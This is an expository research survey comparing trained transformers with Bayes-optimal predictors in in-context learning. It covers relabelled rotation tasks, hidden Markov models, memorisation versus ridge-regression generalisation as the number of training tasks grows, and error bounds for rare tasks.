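Training succeeded when the symbols were fixed. A six-layer transformer with 2.8 million parameters had an entropy error of 0.12 bits, and networks with 25 million and 152 million parameters reached 0.008 and 0.005 bits. When a pair contradicted the rotation after several matches, the network's uncertainty jumped immediately, as the Bayes predictor's does.

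Dalal and colleagues then relabelled the symbols at random in every sequence and began each input with a key that listed the symbols in their order around the circle. The Bayes predictor can use the key to undo the relabelling, so its forecasts are as good as before. The small transformer's error rose to 1.28 bits. Networks with 25, 152 and 316 million parameters had errors of 1.20, 1.19 and 1.17 bits. In a run of 500,000 steps, more than three times the usual length, the error stayed at 1.28 bits from step 10,000 on.

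Judging by the size of this error, the small network had learned to eliminate used outputs and apparently nothing else. A predictor that only eliminates used outputs, as in the earlier bijection task, and does not account for rotations loses log₂ 16! = 44.25 bits over a sequence. The Bayes predictor loses 5 bits on a rotation (1 for the kind of function and 4 for the shift) and 45.25 bits on any other bijection. Averaged over both kinds, the simple predictor loses 19.1 bits more per sequence, or 1.28 bits more per forecast. For this predictor, the entropy error equals the gap to Bayes. The same calculation gives 1.79 bits for 32 symbols and 2.29 for 64, where Dalal and colleagues measured 1.84 and 2.30.

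The larger networks may have improved slightly without using the key. A rotation by 0 leaves every symbol in place under any labelling, so a network can recognise it without the key. Recognising this rotation alone would reduce the error from 1.28 to about 1.20 bits.

### Using the key

Dalal and colleagues checked whether reading the key was the obstacle. A transformer trained only to translate symbols into numbers with the key reached 100 per cent accuracy within 1,500 steps. They trained another to take a symbol, add c to its number and output the symbol for the result. After 150,000 steps it was right 18.6 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. In the original task, a relabelled network paid no more attention to the key than if it had spread its attention evenly over the input. Its error did not change when the key was wrong or missing.

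They conclude that training can produce the lookup and the addition separately but does not combine them. That is plausible, but the combined task also requires a second lookup, from the resulting number back to a symbol, which they did not test separately. Training a network to do both lookups without addition would show whether the failure depends on the addition.

Arbitrary labels alone do not cause the failure. When Dalal and colleagues relabelled the symbols once and kept the new labels for all sequences, the error was only 0.009 bits. A transformer that starts with random vectors for its symbols faces the same task under any fixed labelling. Their second arithmetic task, multiplication by a constant modulo 17, is also the first task under different labels, because the numbers from 1 to 16 are powers of 3 modulo 17 and multiplying by a constant moves each of them the same number of places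 around the circle of powers. Its errors, 0.03 bits with fixed symbols and 1.17 bits with relabelled ones, are therefore not independent evidence about a second kind of arithmetic. The errors of 0.12, 0.03 and 0.009 bits on equivalent tasks also indicate how much the outcome depends on the details of training.

Relabelling in every sequence did no harm when the task required no arithmetic. An involution swaps symbols in pairs, so if it maps 3 to 9, it also maps 9 to 3. Dalal and colleagues mixed involutions that leave no symbol in place with arbitrary bijections of 16 symbols. After two unrelated pairs, such as 3 to 9 and 5 to 12, the probability that the mapping is an involution is 0.55. If the next input is 9 and the output is 3, this probability rises to 0.95, because the output is certain under an involution but has a probability of 1/14 under a random bijection.

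The transformer's error on this task was 0.011 bits with fixed symbols and 0.009 bits with new labels in every sequence and no key. In another test, on 12 symbols, networks had to distinguish involutions from permutations made of 3-cycles. The error was about 0.077 bits with either kind of labelling. In these tasks, the network only has to find an earlier output that equals the current input and look up its partner, which suits attention. Dalal and colleagues suggest that an induction head does this, but they did not look for one in the trained networks.

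Transformers can also learn some arithmetic when the symbols change meaning in every sequence. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) gave a four-layer transformer sequences of up to 200 facts of the form "a times b equals c", where the symbols stood for elements of small groups (sets with an operation like addition or the composition of rotations). The transformer became almost perfectly accurate even when neither the fact in question nor its reverse had appeared before, partly by recognising the identity element and ruling out impossible answers. Its accuracy was only about 60 per cent on questions that required chaining several facts together. These results do not contradict the failure on rotations, because this task had no key to translate, but here too the network had most trouble combining steps.

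### Plateaus and curricula

Even with fixed symbols, training on the rotation task has a long plateau. In the one run that Dalal and colleagues describe, for 80,000 steps the network only ruled out outputs that had already been used, then it suddenly began to recognise rotations. On involutions, the error had already fallen to 0.058 bits after 10,000 steps and continued to fall smoothly.

A curriculum shortened the plateau and made learning about five times as fast. It began with 95 per cent rotations and lowered their share to 50 per cent over the first 30,000 steps. This temporarily changes the task prior, and with it the Bayes predictor, so training must end on the intended mixture. The same curriculum did not help the larger networks with relabelled symbols.

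*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis et al., 2025) studied a task in which a transformer did eventually combine a lookup with arithmetic. Each sequence interleaves segments from several series of five-dimensional vectors. In each series, multiplying a vector by a fixed orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects it, gives the next vector. A label before each segment identifies the series, and the labels change from sequence to sequence. To forecast the first vector after a label, the network must find the right series, recall its last vector and apply its matrix. The error on this forecast stayed high for more than 10 million training examples, then dropped sharply.

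Forecasts for the later vectors in a segment improved much earlier, because the first vector usually reveals which series has resumed. The trained network still relied on that clue and used the label too little. Its forecasts for later vectors got worse as the context included more series, although the label identifies the right series just as well among 19 as among two. Daniels and colleagues also built sequences in which all the series passed through the same vector, so only the label distinguished them. With two series, the error on the next forecast rose from about 0.01 to nearly 1. Such coincidences almost never occur in training, so this second test shows how the network works but is weak evidence of its average gap to Bayes.

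### Representable but not found?

In another experiment with fixed symbols, Dalal and colleagues replaced rotations with affine functions, which map x to ax + b modulo 17, where a is non-zero. There are 272 of these, compared with 16 rotations. Two pairs determine a and b, so the third pair is the first that can distinguish an affine function from an arbitrary bijection. If the third pair fits the affine function determined by the first two, the posterior probability that the function is affine rises from 0.5 to 15/16.

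The transformer with 2.8 million parameters had an average error of 1.11 bits over three runs, and one with 25 million averaged 1.12 bits over eight. By the earlier calculation, a predictor that only eliminates used outputs would have an error of 1.1 or 1.2 bits, depending on whether the last output, which is certain, counts as a forecast. The networks seem to have learned nothing about affine functions. Polynomials of degree 2 to 5 gave errors between 1.05 and 1.42 bits, but they are a less clean test because many are not bijections. No quadratic modulo 17 is a bijection, so a repeated output would give away the answer.

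The experiments do not establish that suitable weights exist or that gradient descent fails to find them. Dalal and colleagues present no weights that solve the affine task or the relabelled rotations, and a larger network could still fail because its architecture is unsuitable. They acknowledge that they did not try a curriculum or longer training on affine functions. The affine runs ended after 150,000 steps, while rotations needed 80,000 without a curriculum, so a plateau only twice as long would have looked like permanent failure. They leave open whether the affine task is unlearnable in principle or only beyond the training methods they used.

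They attribute the failure to the division modulo 17 needed to recover a, which they consider much harder to compute than the subtraction needed for rotations. With only 17 symbols, however, a network can avoid division by counting how many pairs each function fits. Each pair fits exactly 16 of the 272 affine functions, one for each value of a. A feed-forward layer with a unit for each of the 289 possible pairs can mark those 16 functions, and an attention layer can average the marks over the pairs in the context. The true function fits every pair. Two different affine functions agree on at most one input, so after three pairs no other function fits more than one of them. Later layers can read off a and b and compute the output from small tables. The 25-million-parameter network has eight layers, vectors of 512 numbers and 2,048 hidden units per feed-forward layer, which seems to be enough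 room. This is only a sketch, but it makes representation error an unlikely cause of the failure.

One can sketch a solution for relabelled rotations in a similar way, by adding a lookup layer to each end of the six-layer network that works with fixed symbols. The first lookup layer translates symbols into numbers, and the second translates the forecast back into a symbol. The result has eight layers, as many as the 25-million-parameter network.

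Writing out weights that implement a good solution and measuring their loss would show whether the network can represent one. One could then perturb these weights by increasing amounts and resume training. If the network returned to a low loss from nearby starting points but never from ordinary random initializations, the failure would be one of convergence. An easier experiment is to try the curriculum on affine functions, since a single successful run would show that good weights exist and that training can reach them.

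Related experiments suggest that the training procedure matters. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on functions ax + by modulo 29, where x and y are both inputs and the network must infer a and b from examples. An affine function is the special case in which y is always 1. Two layers were enough to learn the task, including for values of a and b that had not occurred in training. But every batch had to contain all the training functions equally often and use the same inputs for each. With independently drawn batches, the network learned none of the functions. Dalal and colleagues drew batches of 64 sequences at random, whereas He and colleagues used 1,024 sequences per batch. The tasks differ, because He and colleagues did not mix in arbitrary bijections and trained on a limited list of functions, but their results still make structured batches worth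 trying.

### Hidden Markov models

Hu and colleagues compared transformers of one to seven layers with a one-layer recurrent network on several kinds of hidden Markov model. Each network trained on five million sequences of 120 observations from one such model, so it could learn the model's probabilities during training and only had to track the hidden state in context. On every task in the comparison, the recurrent network learned faster than the transformers, was at least as accurate, and stayed within 5 per cent of the exact answer over the full 120 observations.

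The transformers' performance depended largely on how quickly old observations lose their influence. In the earlier example with two coins that swap with probability 0.1, each step multiplies the influence of the initial belief by at most 0.8, so little of it remains after 20 steps. Hidden Markov models with random transition probabilities also forget quickly, and a few layers were enough for them at any length tested. The difficult sources move the hidden state around a cycle, with a different cycle for each observed symbol. Old observations keep their influence in these sources, because changing one early symbol can change every later state. The length that a transformer could handle on them roughly doubled with each extra layer, as in the theoretical construction.

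In one variant, the symbols are random, except that the source occasionally emits a signal and then reveals its hidden state. A network can beat a constant forecast only when the state is revealed, and only if it has tracked the state throughout. The recurrent network learned this task, but no transformer with up to seven layers did, even on short sequences.

There is good evidence that the transformers could represent the solution here. Hu and colleagues trained them to output the hidden state of a cyclic source after every observation, with the correct state as the label, and the transformers learned to track it. This task needs nearly the same computation as the one on which they fell short, but it provides information about the state at every step rather than only rarely. The shortfall is therefore probably optimisation error, like the failure on parities without intermediate labels.

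Hu and colleagues also tried two ways to make training easier. The first was a curriculum that started with short sequences and repeatedly doubled their length, which saved time and helped some networks handle longer sequences. The second fed the network's output back into its input every 8 or 12 observations, so that it could build on intermediate results. This slowed training, but it let three- and four-layer transformers succeed on sequences of 60 observations that they could not otherwise handle. It works only if training provides useful information about the intermediate states, so it does not help with the source that rarely reveals its state.

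Chang and Mehta (2025) report mixed results for a six-layer transformer in *Dual Filter*, a paper mainly about a new filtering algorithm. Their source steps through 384 hidden states in a fixed cycle and emits one of 65 symbols from each state, with randomly chosen probabilities. A predictor that knows the source only has to work out where in the cycle the sequence began, and in one of their examples six observations were enough. The transformer's largest error in any symbol's probability was between 0.0001 and 0.1 for one random choice of emission probabilities, but remained high for another.

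The transformer did well when only a few symbols were likely at each step. Chang and Mehta offer no firm explanation, but in that case each symbol is also stronger evidence of the position in the cycle. Too little training is another possible cause of the failures. Their learning-rate schedule covers 2,000 steps of ten sequences each, so if training ended with the schedule, the network had only 20,000 sequences from which to learn roughly 25,000 emission probabilities.

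These results are compatible with the nearly exact filtering that Agarwal and colleagues found. Their training sequences were short, and their models had few hidden states and random transition probabilities, which usually make old observations quickly lose their value for prediction. Transformers also did well on Hu and colleagues' random models, which are similar in this respect. The failures occurred on tasks with long memory, rare feedback or many hidden states. The studies also measure error differently.

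### Falling behind in long prompts

A network may also be close to the Bayes predictor at first and then fall behind as the context grows. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, measured this by dividing the number of examples a network needs to reach a given error by the number the Bayes predictor needs. Their tasks are noisy regression problems in which each function is a sum of sine and cosine waves. The number of frequencies is random, from 1 to 10, and the Bayes predictor averages over this number and the weights of the waves. They trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts of up to 50 examples and tested it on up to 100, for nine combinations of noise and signal strength.

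For easy targets, which required about 19 examples on average, the transformer needed at most 1.1 times as many examples as the Bayes predictor. The ratio rose to about 1.2 for harder targets and 1.45 for the strictest. Standard statistical methods that choose a single number of frequencies did worse than the transformer on short prompts but better on long ones. On strict targets, the transformer failed to match the better methods in about a fifth of cases, even with three times as many examples.

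Joo and Klabjan explain the decline by a gap to Bayes that stops shrinking. Suppose the Bayes predictor's regret after t examples is C/t, while the network's gap is a constant ε. The network reaches a total regret of q when C/t + ε = q, so it needs

1/(1 − ε/q)

times as many examples as the Bayes predictor. If ε is 0.01, the ratio is 1.1 for a target of 0.11 and 1.45 for a target of 0.032. A gap that hardly matters in a short prompt becomes expensive once the Bayes predictor's own regret is small. Below 0.01, the network cannot reach the target with any number of examples. Training does little to prevent this, because the loss penalises an absolute error equally at every position, however small the Bayes predictor's regret has become.

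Some of the decline might come from testing on prompts longer than those used in training, but the ratio was already rising within the first 50 examples. Training on prompts of 100 or 200 examples reduced the gap, and so did making the network up to three times as large, but neither eliminated it in long prompts.

Joo and Klabjan call the inefficiency intrinsic to in-context learning, but their proof doesn't show this. Their theorem assumes that the gap stays above some positive constant and derives the growing need for examples from that assumption. It doesn't prove that every trained network has such a gap. In Feder and Urbanke's experiments on product sources with a fixed table, the gap became very small in long contexts. Joo and Klabjan also kept the learning rate constant throughout training, which can stop the weights from settling at a minimum. Lowering it towards the end would be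 a simple test of whether part of the remaining gap is optimisation error.

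## Training on a limited number of tasks

Suppose a researcher draws a list of tasks once from a wider distribution and generates every training sequence from a task on that list. The optimal predictor for the training data then uses the list as its prior. If the list is short, this predictor can differ greatly from the one that is optimal for the wider distribution. The two are the same when every sequence gets a new task, as in most of the experiments so far.

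### Two priors, two optimal predictors

In a regression with a single weight w, suppose y is wx plus noise of variance 1. The list has two tasks, w = 1 and w = −1, and the context holds one observation, x = 1 and y = 0.5. The prediction error is 0.5 for w = 1 and 1.5 for w = −1, so the likelihood ratio is e^(−0.125) to e^(−1.125), or about 2.72 to 1. The posterior probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269, and the posterior mean of w is tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.46.

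If the two weights came from a standard normal distribution, ridge regression gives the best estimate of a new weight from that distribution, xy/(x² + 1) = 0.25. Researchers often call the ridge predictor generalising and the other predictor memorising, because the latter has to store the list of training weights. Only the memorising predictor is the Bayes predictor for the training data.

| Predictor | Mean squared error on the two training tasks | Mean squared error on new tasks |
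|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Generalising (ridge regression) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These errors are for estimating w from one observation at x = 1. Longer contexts can make the memorising predictor much worse on a new task. If 20 observations at x = 1 average 0.3, ridge regression estimates 0.286, but the memorising predictor estimates more than 0.9999. Its prior rules out a weight of 0.3, so the evidence can only favour 1 over −1.

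### From memorising to ridge regression

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested which of the two predictors a transformer learns. Each of the M training tasks was an eight-dimensional weight vector drawn from a standard normal distribution, with M up to 2²⁰ (about a million). Each training sequence used one of these tasks, chosen at random, and had up to 16 examples, with noise variance 0.25. The inputs and noise were new in every sequence, so a network could memorise the tasks but not the sequences. The main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences.

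For a list w₁, …, w_M, the memorising predictor estimates the weight vector as

Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²),

where Eᵢ is the sum of squared errors that wᵢ makes on the context and σ² is the noise variance. The generalising predictor is again ridge regression.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's error closely followed that of the memorising predictor, very low on the training tasks and high on new ones. As the number of tasks grew further, the transformer approached ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor did. It then did clearly better than the memorising predictor on new tasks, but worse on its training tasks.

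Raventós and colleagues then doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences while keeping the list of tasks fixed. With up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 tasks, the additional data brought the transformer closer to the memorising predictor, as one would expect from more data about the same tasks. From 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tasks on, it brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, on both training tasks and new ones. Training for twice as many steps gave the same threshold as doubling the batch size.

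To test whether the network had merely stored a blurred version of the list of training tasks, the researchers replaced each task in the memorising predictor's prior with a small Gaussian centred on it, choosing the width that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this modified predictor. They also tested tasks midway between pairs of training tasks. With 2⁵ training tasks, the transformer did as badly on these as the memorising predictor, and with 2¹⁵ it did as well as ridge regression.

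The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the dimension, from about 2¹⁴ tasks in eight dimensions to about 2¹⁶ in 32. The memorising predictor needs far more tasks as the dimension grows, because its list must cover a space whose volume grows exponentially. With 2²⁰ tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while the memorising predictor fell further behind as the dimension grew.

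Smaller networks needed fewer training tasks to switch to ridge regression. For a network with half as many layers and vectors half as long, the threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, about an eighth of the main network's. Its layers also had about an eighth as many weights, which would be consistent with a limit on how many tasks a network can store. But widening the main network did not raise its threshold, so storage is probably not the whole explanation. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse.

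### In what sense the result is non-Bayesian

Raventós and colleagues tested the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian inference with the training distribution as its prior. Above the threshold, this hypothesis predicts the wrong outputs, which is why they used "non-Bayesian" in their title. The transformer's outputs are instead nearly Bayes-optimal for a Gaussian prior, from which the training tasks were only a finite sample.

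One possible defence of the hypothesis is that the network had not yet seen enough data to learn the list of tasks. An ideal learner that knew only the wider distribution would also start with the generalising predictor and move to the memorising one as it learned the tasks. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) calculates when this happens for a simple source. A topic is a probability distribution over K symbols, drawn uniformly from all such distributions. A document is T symbols drawn independently from one of M topics. If the topic is unknown, the best estimate of the probability that a given symbol comes next is (count + 1)/(t + K), where count is the number of times that symbol has appeared in the first t symbols. This extends the coin formula to K outcomes.

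The list of topics contains M(K − 1) free numbers. An ideal learner that has to estimate them from N documents has an average excess loss, compared with a learner that knows the list, of about

M(K − 1)/(2NT) nats per symbol.

With 512 topics, 32 symbols and documents of 128 symbols, this is 0.0048 nats after 12,800 documents. The move to the memorising predictor begins when the number of training symbols, NT, reaches MK, which takes only 128 documents here. The amount of data needed to learn the generalising rule depends on K and T but not on the number of topics, so with many topics that rule is learned first.

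One-layer transformers followed these predictions without any fitted parameters. Their losses on training topics lay on one curve when plotted against NT/(MK), even with different numbers of topics and symbols. Their loss on new topics first fell, then rose at the predicted amount of data. Cagnetta and Christensen call this predictor specialised and object to the word "memorising", because the network stores the topics, not the documents it trained on.

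However, a lack of data can hardly explain the regression results. A list of 2¹⁵ tasks in eight dimensions contains 262,144 numbers, and the main network was trained on 128 million sequences with 16 noisy values each. That is about 7,800 values for every number on the list, far more than an ideal learner should need. The cause must be the network or its training.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

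Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat training itself as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors. In their model, a network's forecast after N training steps is a weighted average. The memorising predictor has weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and the generalising predictor has the rest, with

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the generalising predictor's. ΔK is the penalty for the memorising predictor's greater complexity, ln 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β), where K_mem and K_gen are the lengths of the programs that the two predictors need. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate these lengths by compressing each predictor's code and data, including the list of tasks. They fit α, β and γ to the outputs of trained networks.

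Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalises. The first term grows with N, so the memorising predictor's lower loss eventually outweighs the penalty. For example, with invented values of 0.5 for α, 0.1 for γΔL and 10 for ΔK, the memorising predictor has a weight of 0.007 after 2,500 steps, 0.5 after 10,000 and 0.993 after 22,500. If ΔK were doubled, the two predictors would reach equal weight after 40,000 steps instead of 10,000.

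Adding training tasks raises ΔK. It also usually lowers ΔL, because the two predictors become more alike. Both changes delay the switch, so the model predicts that the time to memorisation grows faster than the number of tasks, as it did in experiments. The model also accounts for the effect of network size, since the fitted β was lower for wider networks, which memorised more.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, a classification task and the topic model, which they describe as drawing balls from urns. They fitted the three parameters separately for each of 72 combinations of task and network settings, each with 11 training runs. The formula explained an average of 97 per cent of the variance in the networks' outputs in linear regression. The average agreement was 92 per cent in classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 for urns.

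These figures are impressive, but part of the agreement is to be expected. When the list is long, the two predictors give similar forecasts, so almost any weighted average of them will fit a network that resembles both. The weights in this average are better evidence, because they correlated at 0.98 or more with a separate measure of which predictor each network was closer to. Removing any of the three parameters also made the fit worse. For three classification settings, the researchers had to multiply the estimated length of the generalising program by five, so compressed length is at best a rough measure of what is hard for a transformer.

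Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about whether generalisation lasts. They report that even when a network had enough training tasks to generalise throughout a run of 100,000 steps, it kept moving towards the memorising predictor in relative terms. Such a network could also be getting closer to ridge regression. For example, if its distance from ridge regression fell from 0.10 to 0.08 while its distance from the memorising predictor fell from 0.20 to 0.12, it would have approached both, but the memorising predictor faster.

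Wurgaft and colleagues call this a refutation and think every network would probably memorise after enough training. But their regression example covers lists of at most a few hundred tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained their small network on about a billion sequences, eight times the usual amount for that network, and the threshold did not change. Neither result shows what would happen in much longer runs with tens of thousands of tasks.

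### In-context learning that disappears

Singh and colleagues (2023) observed that transformers classifying handwritten characters lost in-context learning during training, and called this loss transience. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the observation in a setting where either of two strategies can solve every training sequence. Each class of characters has a permanent label, and the context always includes labelled examples of the class in question, so the network can copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights.

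Two tests separate the strategies. One uses new classes with labels that change from sequence to sequence, so only the context helps. The other uses training classes that are missing from the context, so only the weights help. Accuracy on the first test rose early and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the second improved. Networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, or that gain layers during training, relied more on the context than ordinary networks of the same effective depth.

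Transience requires a set of tasks small enough to memorise. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) points out that a run of 200,000 batches of 2,048 contexts, where each context has its own classes, involves about 410 million sets of classes, too many for the weights to store. The number of tasks has a similar effect in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), where the loss on the training tasks always falls during training, but the loss on new tasks rises if there are few training tasks and falls steadily if there are many.

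### Competing circuits

Networks trained on Markov chains can use more than two strategies. Park and colleagues (2024) found four in transformers trained on a fixed list of chains. A network can estimate probabilities from the context alone or infer which listed chain produced the context, and it can do either using the frequencies of single symbols or of pairs.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) examines how two-layer transformers carry out these strategies on chains with ten symbols. The best generalising strategy uses an induction head. The best memorising strategy instead uses a circuit that turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector, averages these vectors over the sequence, and uses the average to retrieve the right transition probabilities from the weights. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this average with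 one from a sequence generated by another chain, the network's predictions followed that chain.

They found two thresholds with different causes. The first, at about 94 chains, depends on whether a network forms an induction head before it memorises the chains. All networks begin by forecasting from symbol frequencies. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorising takes longer with more chains. If the network memorises first, this reduces the error that would otherwise drive the induction head's formation. Near the threshold, the outcome depends on chance, and of 64 networks trained on the same 94 chains from different starting weights, some soon formed an induction head and others did not form one within 50,000 steps.

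Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing only the formation of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorisation, raised the threshold about tenfold. The first intervention left the architecture unchanged, so the network's capacity cannot explain the doubling.

When the number of chains is between the first threshold and a second one at about 7,000, networks first generalise and then memorise. Gibson and colleagues attribute the second threshold to limited capacity. They measured the time from the appearance of the induction head until the training loss fell below that of the best generalising predictor, which is possible only with memorisation. This time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By that formula, the generalising period is four times as long with 4,000 chains as with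 1,000, and becomes infinite at 7,000.

No experiment can directly show that a network will never memorise, so the figure of 7,000 comes from extrapolating a curve. A second estimate, based on the share of chains that networks had memorised, was about 5,000. In a reduced model of the memorising circuit, the limit depended mainly on the length of the averaged vector and the number of layers that decode it. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the limit by a factor of ten.

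If a network can store only a limited number of training tasks, its gap to the Bayes-optimal predictor above that limit is at least partly representation error. Below the limit, a network that still generalises to new tasks has optimisation error, which further training can remove.

### Why the early solution generalises

Neither a race between circuits nor a complexity penalty fully explains why a network that trains on a few listed tasks should come upon the optimal predictor for all the others. The example with weights 1 and −1 suggests an answer. After one observation, the memorising estimate is tanh(xy), which expands into

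xy − (xy)³/3 + 2(xy)⁵/15 − …

for small values of xy. Now suppose a network can so far use y only in proportion, so that its estimate is y times some function of x. The best such estimate for the two training tasks is xy/(x² + 1), which is exactly ridge regression. It depends only on the mean and variance of the weights, and the list has the same mean and variance as the standard normal distribution. Only higher powers of y can exploit the fact that the weights are always 1 or −1.

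*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) develops this idea for kernel regression, in which the features stay fixed and training only adjusts how to combine them. It shows that common kernels learn simple polynomials of the context before complicated ones as the amount of data grows. They first learn the average training task. Next they learn a degree-three term that multiplies an example's value, its input and the new input. This term approximates ridge regression. Higher-degree terms, which depend on finer statistics of the list, come later and move the predictions towards the listed tasks.

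The theory implies that the number of tasks matters less than how closely their statistics resemble those of a Gaussian distribution. Turnbull and Simon chose four tasks in three dimensions with mean zero and equal variance in every direction. A network with fixed random features learned to predict new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after a billion samples.

Turnbull and Simon then trained 12-layer transformers on lists of 256 tasks in eight dimensions. The lists had the same mean and covariance but differed in their fourth-order statistics, which the paper summarises as kurtosis. The transformer trained on an ordinary random list began to memorise first. With the excess kurtosis reduced to 30 per cent, the transformer generalised for longer, and with none it generalised for the whole run. The memorising predictors for these lists differed only slightly, so differences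 between those predictors do not explain the delay. This is good evidence that the theory describes a real effect in transformers, though only for linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalisation here is a form of underfitting, whereas Raventós and colleagues argue that underfitting alone does not explain their threshold. Both agree that the networks have not reached the minimum of the training loss, but they disagree about whether longer training would get them there. One could test this by giving a network each task's identity as a hint until it memorises more tasks than the threshold, then removing the hint and continuing to train. If the loss were still low without the hint, limited capacity would not be what prevents memorisation.

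### When missing the optimum helps

A list of training tasks is a finite sample from the wider distribution, and the memorising predictor overfits it. In the opening example, its error on new tasks is 0.56, compared with 0.50 for ridge regression. In Bottou and Bousquet's accounting, the difference of 0.06 is finite-data error. A network that trains on the same two tasks but ends up at ridge regression has an optimisation error of −0.06, which cancels the finite-data error. On the two training tasks, this network has a gap to Bayes of 0.05 in squared error.

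Whether that gap is a defect depends on the tasks the network will face after training. If it will face only the training tasks, ridge regression is less accurate and offers no benefit in return. Failing to reach the optimum also doesn't always help on new tasks. The transformers that never learned to use the key in the rotation task also failed to match the Bayes predictor, but what they learned instead was no better suited to new rotations.

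Training on more tasks is a more reliable way to get a generalising predictor than stopping at the right moment. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, bound the difference between a model's average loss on its training sequences and its expected loss over the whole task distribution. For a fixed sequence length, the main bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks halve it. Training on more sequences from the same few tasks can worsen generalisation, as Raventós and colleagues found when the number of tasks was below their threshold.

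Training a network on more tasks does not necessarily make it less accurate on those tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports that training on more tasks improved a kernel method's predictions on new tasks but made it less accurate on the training tasks. For a model that could also learn its features, the main effect was better predictions on new tasks.

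## What agreement with the Bayes predictor does and does not show

A small average gap to the Bayes predictor does not by itself show that the network predicts well on every task, that it stays Bayesian outside its training conditions, or that it computes a posterior internally.

### Rare tasks

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how badly a network can do on one task when its average gap is small. Let η be the total gap to Bayes over a whole sequence, in bits, and w the prior probability of the task. Their error measure is the squared difference between the forecast and the task's true probabilities, summed over the possible symbols and over all positions in the sequence. On average over the prior, the network's error exceeds the Bayes predictor's by at most 0.69η. On a single task, they prove only that

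error ≤ 1.1 × [log₂(1/w) + η/w].

The Bayes predictor's own error on that task is at most 0.69 log₂(1/w), so the term η/w is the price of approximation.

To show that a predictor can incur this penalty, Li and Teng alter the Bayes predictor where doing so raises the average loss least. Suppose one task, with prior probability 0.0001, always produces the same sequence of zeros and ones. Suppose also that no other task fits the first few symbols, so only one sequence in 10,000 begins this way. After those symbols, the Bayes predictor gives the correct next symbol a probability of 1. Replacing its next 100 forecasts with 1/2, and leaving all others unchanged, adds one bit of loss per replaced forecast in one sequence out of 10,000, which raises the average loss by 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 bits.

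On the task itself, each of these forecasts has a squared error of (1 − ½)² + (0 − ½)² = ½, for a total of 50. For η = 0.01 and w = 0.0001, the theorem's upper bound is 124, while the Bayes predictor's error is at most 9.2. Averaged over the prior, the added error is only 0.005.

The example works only with long sequences. If only 20 symbols followed the opening, the same replacement could add at most 10 to the error. Under Solomonoff's prior, sequences have no fixed end, and the permitted error doubles with each extra bit of program length. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order are possible on infinitely many sources.

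These theorems show what a small gap permits, not what trained networks do. But a random test would usually miss a failure on the damaged task. With 500 test episodes, as in the coin experiments, the chance of drawing that task even once is about 5 per cent. Many measured gaps are also far larger than 0.01 bits. In Feder and Urbanke's hardest task, the best network's total gap over 1,024 predictions averaged 8.5 bits across sources. A gap of 850 bits on 1 per cent of the sources and zero on the rest would give the same average. There is no evidence that the network's errors were so concentrated, but the average does not rule it out.

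Li and Teng also bound the error when the mix of tasks changes after training. If the new prior gives no task more than C times its training weight, the network's average error exceeds that of the Bayes predictor for the new prior by at most

0.69 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

When C = 1, this reduces to the average bound. If all the test tasks come from a family that made up 1 per cent of the training tasks, then C = 100, and the bound is 8.9 for η = 0.01. Even with η = 0 the bound would be 4.6, because an exact Bayes predictor for the old prior must still infer that the task comes from this family. Raising the family's share of the training data to 20 per cent lowers the bound to 2.1, if η stays at 0.01. If the new prior includes a task that the old one excluded, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

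Changing the loss can also protect rare tasks. Li and Teng consider averaging the square of a sequence's log loss, which penalises very large losses more heavily. In the bound for a single task, √(η/w) then replaces η/w, where η is now the excess in the new loss. However, the predictor that minimises this loss is no longer the Bayes predictor, because it gives improbable sequences more probability than the Bayes predictor does.

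### Improbable, impossible and overlong prompts

The Bayes predictor still gives a definite forecast for an improbable prompt, but training does little to make a network match it. Feder and Urbanke's tests on such prompts gave mixed results.

The Bayes predictor is undefined on a prompt that has probability zero under every task in the prior, because Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero. In the bijection task, this happens when two different inputs have the same output. Any prediction a network makes after such a prompt is compatible with perfect training.

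The prior often still determines the right forecast for a prompt longer than any in training. The formula (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), for example, is as valid after 1,000 flips as after ten. But if training sequences stop at 20 flips, the training loss contains no term for later positions, so even a gap of exactly zero does not guarantee accurate forecasts there. The transformers of Agarwal and colleagues, for instance, lost accuracy soon after passing the training length. Li and Teng leave longer test sequences as an open problem.

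### Regression with unfamiliar inputs

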